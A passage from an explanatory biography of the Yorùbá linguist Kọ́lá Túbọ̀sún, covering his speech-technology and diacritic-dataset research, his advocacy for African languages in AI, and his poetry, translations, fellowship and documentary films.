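Ògúnrèmí and colleagues tested speech recognition by training programs on 15,000 of the recorded sentences and trying them on 4,000 others. They measured the word error rate, which counts mistakes as a percentage of the words spoken. A program trained from scratch had an error rate of 69.7%, which makes it almost useless. A model already trained on speech in 128 languages had a rate of 40.6% after further training on Yorùbá. Adding statistics on which words tend to follow one another lowered the rate to 23.8%.

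That is still about one mistake in every four words, on a fairly easy test. The speakers read prepared sentences in a booth, and the team had screened them for a standard north-western accent. Everyday speech is messier, and Túbọ̀sún acknowledges that recordings of people switching between Yorùbá and English are still needed. Dialects are another problem. Anuoluwapo Aremu, a co-author who credits Túbọ̀sún for an introduction to computational linguistics, later helped test existing speech recognition and translation systems on regional dialects. In Global Voices' *A group of Nigerian linguists are training AI tools on Yoruba language dialects*, Aremu reports that the systems performed badly until the researchers trained them further.

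The researchers also built synthetic voices, each from about five hours of speech, and asked 70 people to judge them. They trained a second version of each voice on text without diacritics.

| Voice | Naturalness, with diacritics | Naturalness, without diacritics |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 3.98 | 1.86 |
| Female | 2.82 | 1.50 |

The male voice's result on this five-point scale supports the team's conclusion that five hours of data can be enough for a good single voice. The female voice had about as much data but did much worse, so other factors also matter.

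The drop without diacritics is a problem for a prediction Túbọ̀sún made in his 2025 essay on Yorùbá spelling disputes. He wrote that AI and speech technology would make spelling "less and less relevant as we gradually revert to sound". That may come true for people who talk to their phones, but the software in this experiment learned to speak from written sentences, and its speech was far better when those sentences had full diacritics.

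### The sentences as a separate resource

In October 2026 the team released the written sentences separately, after fixing Unicode errors in the file. The sentences can be used to train programs that restore missing diacritics to plain text. Túbọ̀sún and colleagues tested a simple program of this kind, which uses the previous word to choose the most likely marked form of each word. They compared their sentences with MENYO-20k, an older collection they had drawn on for some of their material, and measured the share of words the program got right.

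| Training text | Tested on ÌròyìnSpeech | Tested on MENYO-20k |
|---|---|---|
| ÌròyìnSpeech | 86.5% | 84.2% |
| MENYO-20k | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Both, in full | 87.2% | 87.0% |

The programs in the first two rows were trained on equal amounts of text. The one trained on ÌròyìnSpeech did almost as well on the other collection's test as the program trained for it, but the reverse was not true. The researchers admit that this result probably looks better than it should, because the same people wrote the ÌròyìnSpeech training and test sentences. Some of the improvement from combining the collections may come from having twice as much text.

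Even careful editors disagree about diacritics. The team matched 1,112 of their sentences to the published originals and found different marks in 34% of them, although about 95% of the words agreed. Some changes corrected mistakes, but others probably introduced them. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote and ran the scripts for these analyses under Túbọ̀sún's direction.

The release also corrected a legal mistake. The 2023 paper had offered the material under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, but both of the older datasets it drew on had non-commercial terms. The editors had rewritten the borrowed sentences so heavily that they could no longer reliably distinguish them from their own, so they put the whole text under a non-commercial licence. Túbọ̀sún had hoped the project would help people build commercial products as well as do research. Companies can still use the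 sentences the team gave to Common Voice, which are in the public domain.

The text is unreliable as a record of the news because the editors replaced many foreign and northern Nigerian names so that readers would not slip into English pronunciation mid-sentence. For example, they changed Kaduna, a state in northern Nigeria, to Ọ̀yọ́, in the Yorùbá-speaking south-west. Túbọ̀sún and colleagues call the result "Yorùbá prose about a lightly fictionalised Nigeria". The changes are harmless in a pronunciation exercise, but a language model trained on the text could learn false facts.

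### The argument about African languages and AI

Túbọ̀sún's public argument began with access to ordinary machines. Speaking in Seoul in January 2018, he described exclusion by language as a form of poverty. He said that hardly any Nigerian cash machines worked in a local language, so people who spoke no English stayed away from banks. Farmers in the north had to learn English before they could read the manuals for their equipment.

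At Sussex in 2019, Túbọ̀sún pointed out that Apple's voice assistant, Siri, spoke Swedish, Norwegian and Danish, which by his figures had about 20 million speakers between them, but not Yorùbá, which had more than 40 million. The comparison shows that companies do not choose languages by the number of speakers, but prejudice need not be the reason, since Scandinavian customers have more money to spend. He had made a similar point in Seoul, telling his hosts that technology companies supported Korean because they cared about Koreans' buying power.

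By 2025 he was applying the argument to AI. He spoke about African languages and technology in New York that March, at an event listed in Barnard College's *For Whom the Language Bells Toll* (2025), and quoted from the talk in Boston a few weeks later. He said the languages that work best in AI are often those that did well in the early internet and, before that, in print. AI systems learn from what people have already written and recorded, so a language with few books and websites starts at a disadvantage, and its speakers have to use AI in English or go without it.

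Good evidence supports the link with print. Vukosi Marivate, a South African computer scientist, told O'Brien and Asadu that colonial authorities often allowed religious texts in African languages but feared what people might write in other books. Religious translations still make up most of the Yorùbá text in the standard multilingual collections, and Túbọ̀sún and colleagues say that models trained on them handle scripture well and modern speech poorly. *Bridging Gaps in Natural Language Processing for Yorùbá* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2025) reviewed 105 studies from 2014 to 2024 and also found a shortage of annotated text. It lists people's abandonment of Yorùbá online as another obstacle, which companies cannot fix by themselves.

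To address this, Túbọ̀sún wants more clean data, but also more literature in African languages, because books and translations become training text for later software. He also wants schools to teach in Nigerian languages. A 1977 government policy recommended this for the first years of education, but he told Isele Magazine that few schools ever followed it. He visited a Welsh-language school in 2016 and became convinced that its pupils, many from English-speaking homes, did better than those taught in English. One visit is weak evidence for Nigeria, where a school may have pupils with several first languages.

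He also wants Africans to invent technology, not only use translated foreign products. At Sussex he pointed out that nobody had needed English to design a Korean car, yet Nigerian universities turn away applicants who lack a good grade in English.

Money is a constant difficulty. In 2021 he was working on speech recognition for Hausa and Igbo and told O'Brien and Asadu, "We are funding ourselves." In 2021 and 2022 he was also a member of the Lacuna Fund's technical advisory panel for language, which identified gaps in the available data and chose projects to support. The fund's backers included Google's charitable arm and the Rockefeller Foundation.

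He has sometimes criticised the companies too harshly. In The Linguist (2022), he wrote that no big technology company had released any work specifically for Nigerian or African languages, but Google had already released the five-hour Yorùbá collection that he helped to make and put his Nigerian characters into Gboard. The complaint was fairer if he meant finished products that people could talk to. Google has since done more on those too, announcing in October 2024 that it was adding Yorùbá and 14 other African languages to voice search and to dictation in Gboard and Translate, according to Global Voices' *Why tech giants must do more for African language inclusion* (2024).

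In the April 2025 Boston talk, Túbọ̀sún described watching an interview with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in which the speakers switched between English, Russian and Ukrainian. AI had translated the conversation and imitated their voices, so Túbọ̀sún heard everything in English and did not notice the changes of language. He said this "still isn't possible today in Yorùbá", or in any African language he knew.

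Dubbing of this kind needs software that can recognise speech, translate it and speak the result in a copy of the speaker's voice. Some of these parts already existed for Yorùbá when he spoke. Google had announced Yorùbá dictation six months earlier, and his own team had built a fairly natural male voice by the end of 2023. The parts would still have to be joined smoothly in one program, and if a recogniser got one word in four wrong, its errors would carry over into the translation. But AI has improved quickly since April 2025, so his statement may not describe what dubbing software can do in late 2026.

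## What has Túbọ̀sún written, translated and filmed, and how has it been recognised?

Túbọ̀sún has published two books of his own poems and a book of poems he translated into Yorùbá. He has also translated short stories, edited magazines and anthologies, and directed a documentary about the writer Wole Soyinka. His literary work often deals with the same problems as his software, especially names and mistranslation.

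### Poems about Illinois

The Nigerian magazine Saraba released Túbọ̀sún's *Attempted Speech*, a free chapbook of poems about fatherhood, in September 2015. His first full book, *Edwardsville by Heart*, draws on his three years in Illinois. The African literature website Brittle Paper (2018) called it a meeting place of "travelogue, memoir, and poetry".

The book came out in November 2018, the date given on Túbọ̀sún's own page for it, KTravula's *Edwardsville by Heart*. Brittle Paper introduced it as his debut in October 2018. The Miles Morland Foundation, a British charity that supports African writers, gives November 2016, but since the month is correct, the year is probably a typing error.

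The book was well received, mostly by literary websites and fellow writers. Brittle Paper named it among 48 notable African books of 2018, according to *Poetry collections*, a page on Túbọ̀sún's website. Literary Everything's *Edwardsville by Heart* (2018), a reader's review, gave it eight out of ten. The reviewer enjoyed piecing together the stories behind the poems but could not connect with a few of the poems, and thought this might come from not reading much poetry.

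### Translating into Yorùbá

In March 2016 Jalada, a pan-African writers' collective, published Túbọ̀sún's Yorùbá translation of "The Upright Revolution", a fable by the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o. It was part of a project that translated the story into 61 languages, according to the *Translations* page on Túbọ̀sún's website. He later translated Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's story "The Shivering" for the journal Absinthe in 2019, and Haruki Murakami's "Confessions of a Shinagawa Monkey" in 2022.

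Túbọ̀sún translated the Murakami story as "Ìjẹ́wọ́ Ìnàkí Shìnágawà Kan". He added tone marks to the Japanese place name so that Yorùbá readers would know how to pitch it, but kept the "sh", which Yorùbá would spell "ṣ".

He also provided Yorùbá subtitles and advised on dialect for *Ẹlẹ́ṣin Ọba* (2022), a film that EbonyLife and Netflix made from Soyinka's play *Death and the King's Horseman*. Soyinka wrote the play in English, although most of its characters are Yorùbá. Túbọ̀sún has translated Yorùbá poems into English for the Poetry Translation Centre in London, including some by his father, Túbọ̀sún Ọládàpọ̀.

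His longest translation is *Ìgbà Èwe* (2021), which prints his Yorùbá versions of 26 poems beside the originals from *Childhood*, by the American philosopher and poet Emily Grosholz. UNICEF supported the book, and a share of the proceeds goes to Nigerian children's organisations. In *Poetic evolution*, a 2022 essay for The Linguist, Túbọ̀sún recalls that he expected few obstacles because he had spoken Yorùbá all his life and was a linguist and writer by profession. The essay is about how a translator ends up doing a lexicographer's job and helping the language grow.

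Karin Barber, a British scholar who edited the first Yorùbá novel, wrote that the translation conveys "a lived world grounded in Pennsylvania" while drawing on Yorùbá poetry. She wrote this for the book's publicity, where praise is expected, but few people outside Nigeria are better qualified to judge its Yorùbá.

### The Premio Ostana

The Premio Ostana is an annual Italian prize for people who write in their mother tongues, particularly minority languages. Ostana is a mountain village in the province of Cuneo, where the traditional language is Occitan, a relative of Catalan also spoken in southern France. The village council has run the prize with a cultural association, Chambra d'Oc, since 2008. By 2024 it had honoured 88 authors in 47 languages, according to an Ostana Prize press release (2024).

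Túbọ̀sún received his award at the eighth edition, in June 2016. The Guardian Nigeria's *Tobosun Receives International Award For Mother Tongue Literature 2016* reported that he won it for defending an indigenous language and for "educational and informative activities". The newspaper called it the International Award, a category for authors who write in minority languages, but Túbọ̀sún and the Poetry Translation Centre call it the Special Prize. "Special Prize" fits the reported reasons better, because he was then known for YorubaName and had not yet published a full book.

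His *Translations* page now describes the prize as recognition for advocacy "through translation". That description seems to have been added later, since Nigerian newspapers announced the award in January 2016, two months before his translation of Ngũgĩ's story appeared.

His biographies also call him the first African recipient. The organisers' records are consistent with this but don't prove it. A notice about the prize on the website of the International Decade of Indigenous Languages, a UNESCO programme, names 37 of the 46 languages honoured in the first 14 editions. Of these, only Yorùbá and Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria, are African. The list appears to follow the order of the awards, since Basque, Kurdish, Cheyenne and Corsican come in the same order as the winners who wrote in them. Kabyle comes after Yorùbá, so it was probably honoured later. But the list omits nine languages,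 and an earlier African winner could have written in a European language.

### At the British Library

Túbọ̀sún spent 2019–20 in London as one of two research fellows at the British Library under Chevening, the British government's international scholarship scheme. His task was to study the library's Yorùbá collections, identify gaps and suggest directions for later researchers. He reported his findings in posts on the library's *Asian and African studies blog*.

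In the first, from December 2019, he argued that discussions of African literature tend to begin with English-language novels of the 1950s and overlook what Africans had already written in their own languages. Nigeria's first newspaper, founded in Abẹ́òkuta in 1859, was in Yorùbá and English and had about 3,000 subscribers at its peak. In 1929 the newspaper editor I. B. Thomas wrote and serialised what scholars generally consider the first Yorùbá novel, told as letters from a dying woman about her many lovers.

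Túbọ̀sún also came across the original typescript of Soyinka's *Ìdànrè*, with the author's handwriting and musical directions on it.

The most practical result for other researchers was a guide to Yorùbá books published between 1843 and 1879, with a bibliography showing where to find digital copies. *Early Yorùbá books online at the British Library* (2020), a notice from the German African studies association (VAD), recommended it to scholars. In 2022 Túbọ̀sún published an overview of the whole collection in a Cambridge University Press journal. The pandemic halted a Yorùbá scriptwriting workshop planned for April 2020.

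### How Èṣù became the devil

The fellowship also led him to the source of a mistranslation of Èṣù that he had tried to correct at Google. In Yorùbá religion, Èṣù is a messenger between the other deities and human beings, and his errands can turn out well or badly for the people he meets. The philosopher Sophie Olúwọlé compared him to a policeman, who enforces rules that others have made.

Christian missionaries needed a Yorùbá word for Satan, a wholly evil figure. Samuel Àjàyí Crowther, a Yorùbá man who later became a bishop, chose "Èṣù". In early 2020 Túbọ̀sún found this translation in Crowther's *Vocabulary of the Yoruba Language* of 1843, which is older than the Bible translation that many people assumed was its source. Later dictionaries, including one from 2003, repeated the translation, and so did Google Translate.

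Under the correction made during Túbọ̀sún's first contract at Google, Google Translate would keep the deity's name in English as "Esu", translate "demon" as Ànjọ̀nú, and translate "devil" as Bìlísì, a Yorùbá form of the Arabic Iblis. Speakers already knew Bìlísì, and a later version of the Bible had used it in the line "deliver us from evil", but it is still a borrowing from another religion. In an epigraph in Túbọ̀sún's book of poems on the subject, the scholar Ọlásọpé Oyèláràn holds that the paired idea of "good and evil" has no place in indigenous Yorùbá thought, which may explain why a native word was hard to find.

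Túbọ̀sún acknowledges that most people in Nigeria now use Èṣù to mean the devil, which complicates the correction. "Ọmọ Èṣù" is an insult meaning "child of the devil". Translating it as "child of Esu" would respect the deity's worshippers but lose the insult. Túbọ̀sún sided with common usage in the spelling dispute over "Ówàńbẹ̀", but here he wants to reverse it. The difference is that a spelling with m harms nobody, whereas people who worship Èṣù have to hear their deity's name used for Satan. In Cuba and Brazil, descendants of enslaved Yorùbá people still honour Èṣù alongside the other deities.

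### The London poems

Túbọ̀sún's *Èṣù at the Library* (2024) opens with three short definitions of the deity, from Soyinka, Crowther and the website GodChecker.com, and misdates Crowther's to 1847. The book has three parts, "White", "Black" and "Red". The first is mostly about arriving and living in London, with titles such as "A Linguist at Primark". The second contains the title poem and many poems about the pandemic, and the third includes "Soldiers in Lagos". Túbọ̀sún dedicates the book partly to the people killed on 20 October 2020, when soldiers at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos shot at young Nigerians protesting against police violence.

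In the opening poem, "Lingua Fracas", a single vowel causes a misunderstanding on a plane leaving Lagos. A stewardess tells a Nigerian passenger that she lives in Bristol, and he replies that his sister lives there too and is a nurse. Despite his years of practice at sounding British, he pronounces "nurse" as "Naw-se". The stewardess hears "north" and answers, "Oh, I live in the North too", but everyone else in earshot notices the slip.

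In the next poem, "Airport Pickup", the speaker reads the names on drivers' signs and guesses about the people named. He wonders whether "Smale" is a misspelling of "Small". The only name he recognises is a Yorùbá one, Bádé Adébọ̀wálé, on an electronic slate. The next line reads "Welcome brother. The limousine is not yours", and the speaker leaves to take the train.

Both poems are funny and easy to follow, and they rely more on things overheard and misread than on argument. The Arthub's *Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún to read from new poetry collection at Oxford University, UK* (2024) describes the collection's Èṣù as "a permanent resident of the British Library".

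### AI and poetry translation at Oxford

When Túbọ̀sún read poems from the book at Oxford in November 2024, the announcement on OxTalks, the university's events site, listed a discussion of how AI translation tools represent Yorùbá and other African languages. There is no sign that he used AI to write the poems.

He also joined an Oxford research project on AI and poetry in 2024–25, led by Matthew Reynolds, a professor of English. *AI, Decoloniality and Creative Poetry Translation*, the project's page at Oxford's centre for comparative criticism and translation (OCCT), lists him among more than 30 participants. Reynolds wanted to find out whether chatbots such as ChatGPT could do more with a poem than older tools such as Google Translate, which treat a language as one standard form. Chatbot users can ask for a dialect, a historical style or a particular rhyme scheme. Participants were to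 try this in their own languages, share the results and keep diaries. Where a chatbot did badly, they were to work out what it would need in order to improve.

In a later report with the same title, *AI, Decoloniality and Creative Poetry Translation*, Reynolds found that, given detailed instructions and texts to imitate, ChatGPT could translate in more varied ways than he could. He had it translate a little-known Armenian-Italian poet in the styles of Christina Rossetti and T. S. Eliot. The project also produced Translalia (2026), an app that gives translators several possible versions to choose from.

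These results offer little evidence about Yorùbá. Reynolds's report lists Swahili but not Yorùbá among the group's languages, and neither the report nor the app's credits name Túbọ̀sún. He appears to have dropped out or played only a small part, and he does not seem to have published any conclusions. His best-known remarks on AI translation from that period, in his April 2025 talk in Boston, were about dubbing an interview, where accuracy matters more than style.

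### Soyinka, a book and a film

In 2018 Túbọ̀sún won a Morland Writing Scholarship, worth £18,000, to write a book about Soyinka, who in 1986 became the first African to win the Nobel Prize in Literature. The proposal on the Miles Morland Foundation's website starts from Soyinka's life as a traveller and hunter and moves on to Nigeria's large animals, landscape, conservation and literary history. This is broader than a biography, which is what some accounts call the planned book.

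The book has not appeared. *Short bio*, the biography on Túbọ̀sún's website in November 2026, lists his three poetry books but does not mention it, even as a work in progress. Some of the research went into a film instead. *Essays & Criticism*, a list of his articles, traces the film to "A House for Mister Ṣóyínká", his 2018 essay for the magazine Popula about a day he spent with Soyinka in Ibadan.

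The film, *Ebrohimie Road: A Museum of Memory* (2024), is about the bungalow at the University of Ibadan where Soyinka was living when the government arrested him in 1967. Nigeria had just gone to war over the secession of Biafra, in the south-east. According to The Republic, a Nigerian magazine, Soyinka criticised the war in newspaper articles and joined a group that wanted to stop arms reaching either side. The group hoped that a "third force" could then end both the secession and military rule. The government arrested Soyinka after he crossed the front line to talk to the Biafran leader, Ojukwu.

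Túbọ̀sún directed and produced the documentary, which opened in July 2024 and has since screened in London, New York and New Orleans. According to his biography, Harvard, Yale, Columbia, Chicago and the University of Pennsylvania hold it in their African studies collections. These holdings are good evidence that librarians consider it useful for teaching and research.

### Magazines and reissues

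During the fellowship, Túbọ̀sún complained that no reputable institution in Nigeria still published fiction, drama or poetry in the country's own languages. Writers mostly published such work themselves, without editors or critics. In December 2020 he launched OlongoAfrica, an online magazine of literature and journalism that has provided a small outlet for this work. It published his Murakami translation and, in 2023, a multilingual anthology. The magazine belongs to the Brick House Cooperative, a group of independent publications that he helped found.

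OlongoAfrica also republishes older work. In 2022 its press reissued *An African Abroad*, a 1963 memoir by Ọlábísí Àjàlá, who left Nigeria on a motor scooter in 1957 and visited 87 countries, interviewing Nehru and Khrushchev. The book had been out of print since its London publisher folded. Túbọ̀sún edited the new edition and wrote a preface, and Àjàlá's family in Australia helped produce it.

In 2023, the Open Society Foundations paid for Túbọ̀sún to digitise *Black Orpheus*, a literary journal that the German editor Ulli Beier had started in Ibadan in 1957. It ran until 1975 and helped to shape modern African literature. Túbọ̀sún drew on copies he had collected, and OlongoAfrica presented the digitised issues in March 2025.

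### Roles in late 2026

Túbọ̀sún's November 2026 biography still lists him as publisher of OlongoAfrica and Africa co-editor of *Best Literary Translations*, as does the New Orleans Poetry Festival, where he spoke that April. The Texas publisher Deep Vellum began the annual anthology in 2024. Its four co-editors choose poems, stories and essays from journals with American ties, and a guest editor joins them each year. The series will continue until at least 2027.

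Túbọ̀sún founded YorubaName and still develops its software, as his 2026 papers on the keyboard and speech program show, but neither biography gives him a title there.

In February 2021 the Nigerian press reported that the Yorùbá Academy had appointed Túbọ̀sún programme director. He has probably left this post too, since both 2026 biographies omit it, but there seems to have been no public announcement of his departure, so the date is unknown.

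He is now directing *Life Turns Man Up and Down*, a documentary about Onitsha market literature, planned for 2027. These cheap popular pamphlets, most of them in English, were sold in the decades around independence by printers in Onitsha, a city in Igbo-speaking south-eastern Nigeria. With this film, he will move away from both Yorùbá and Soyinka.
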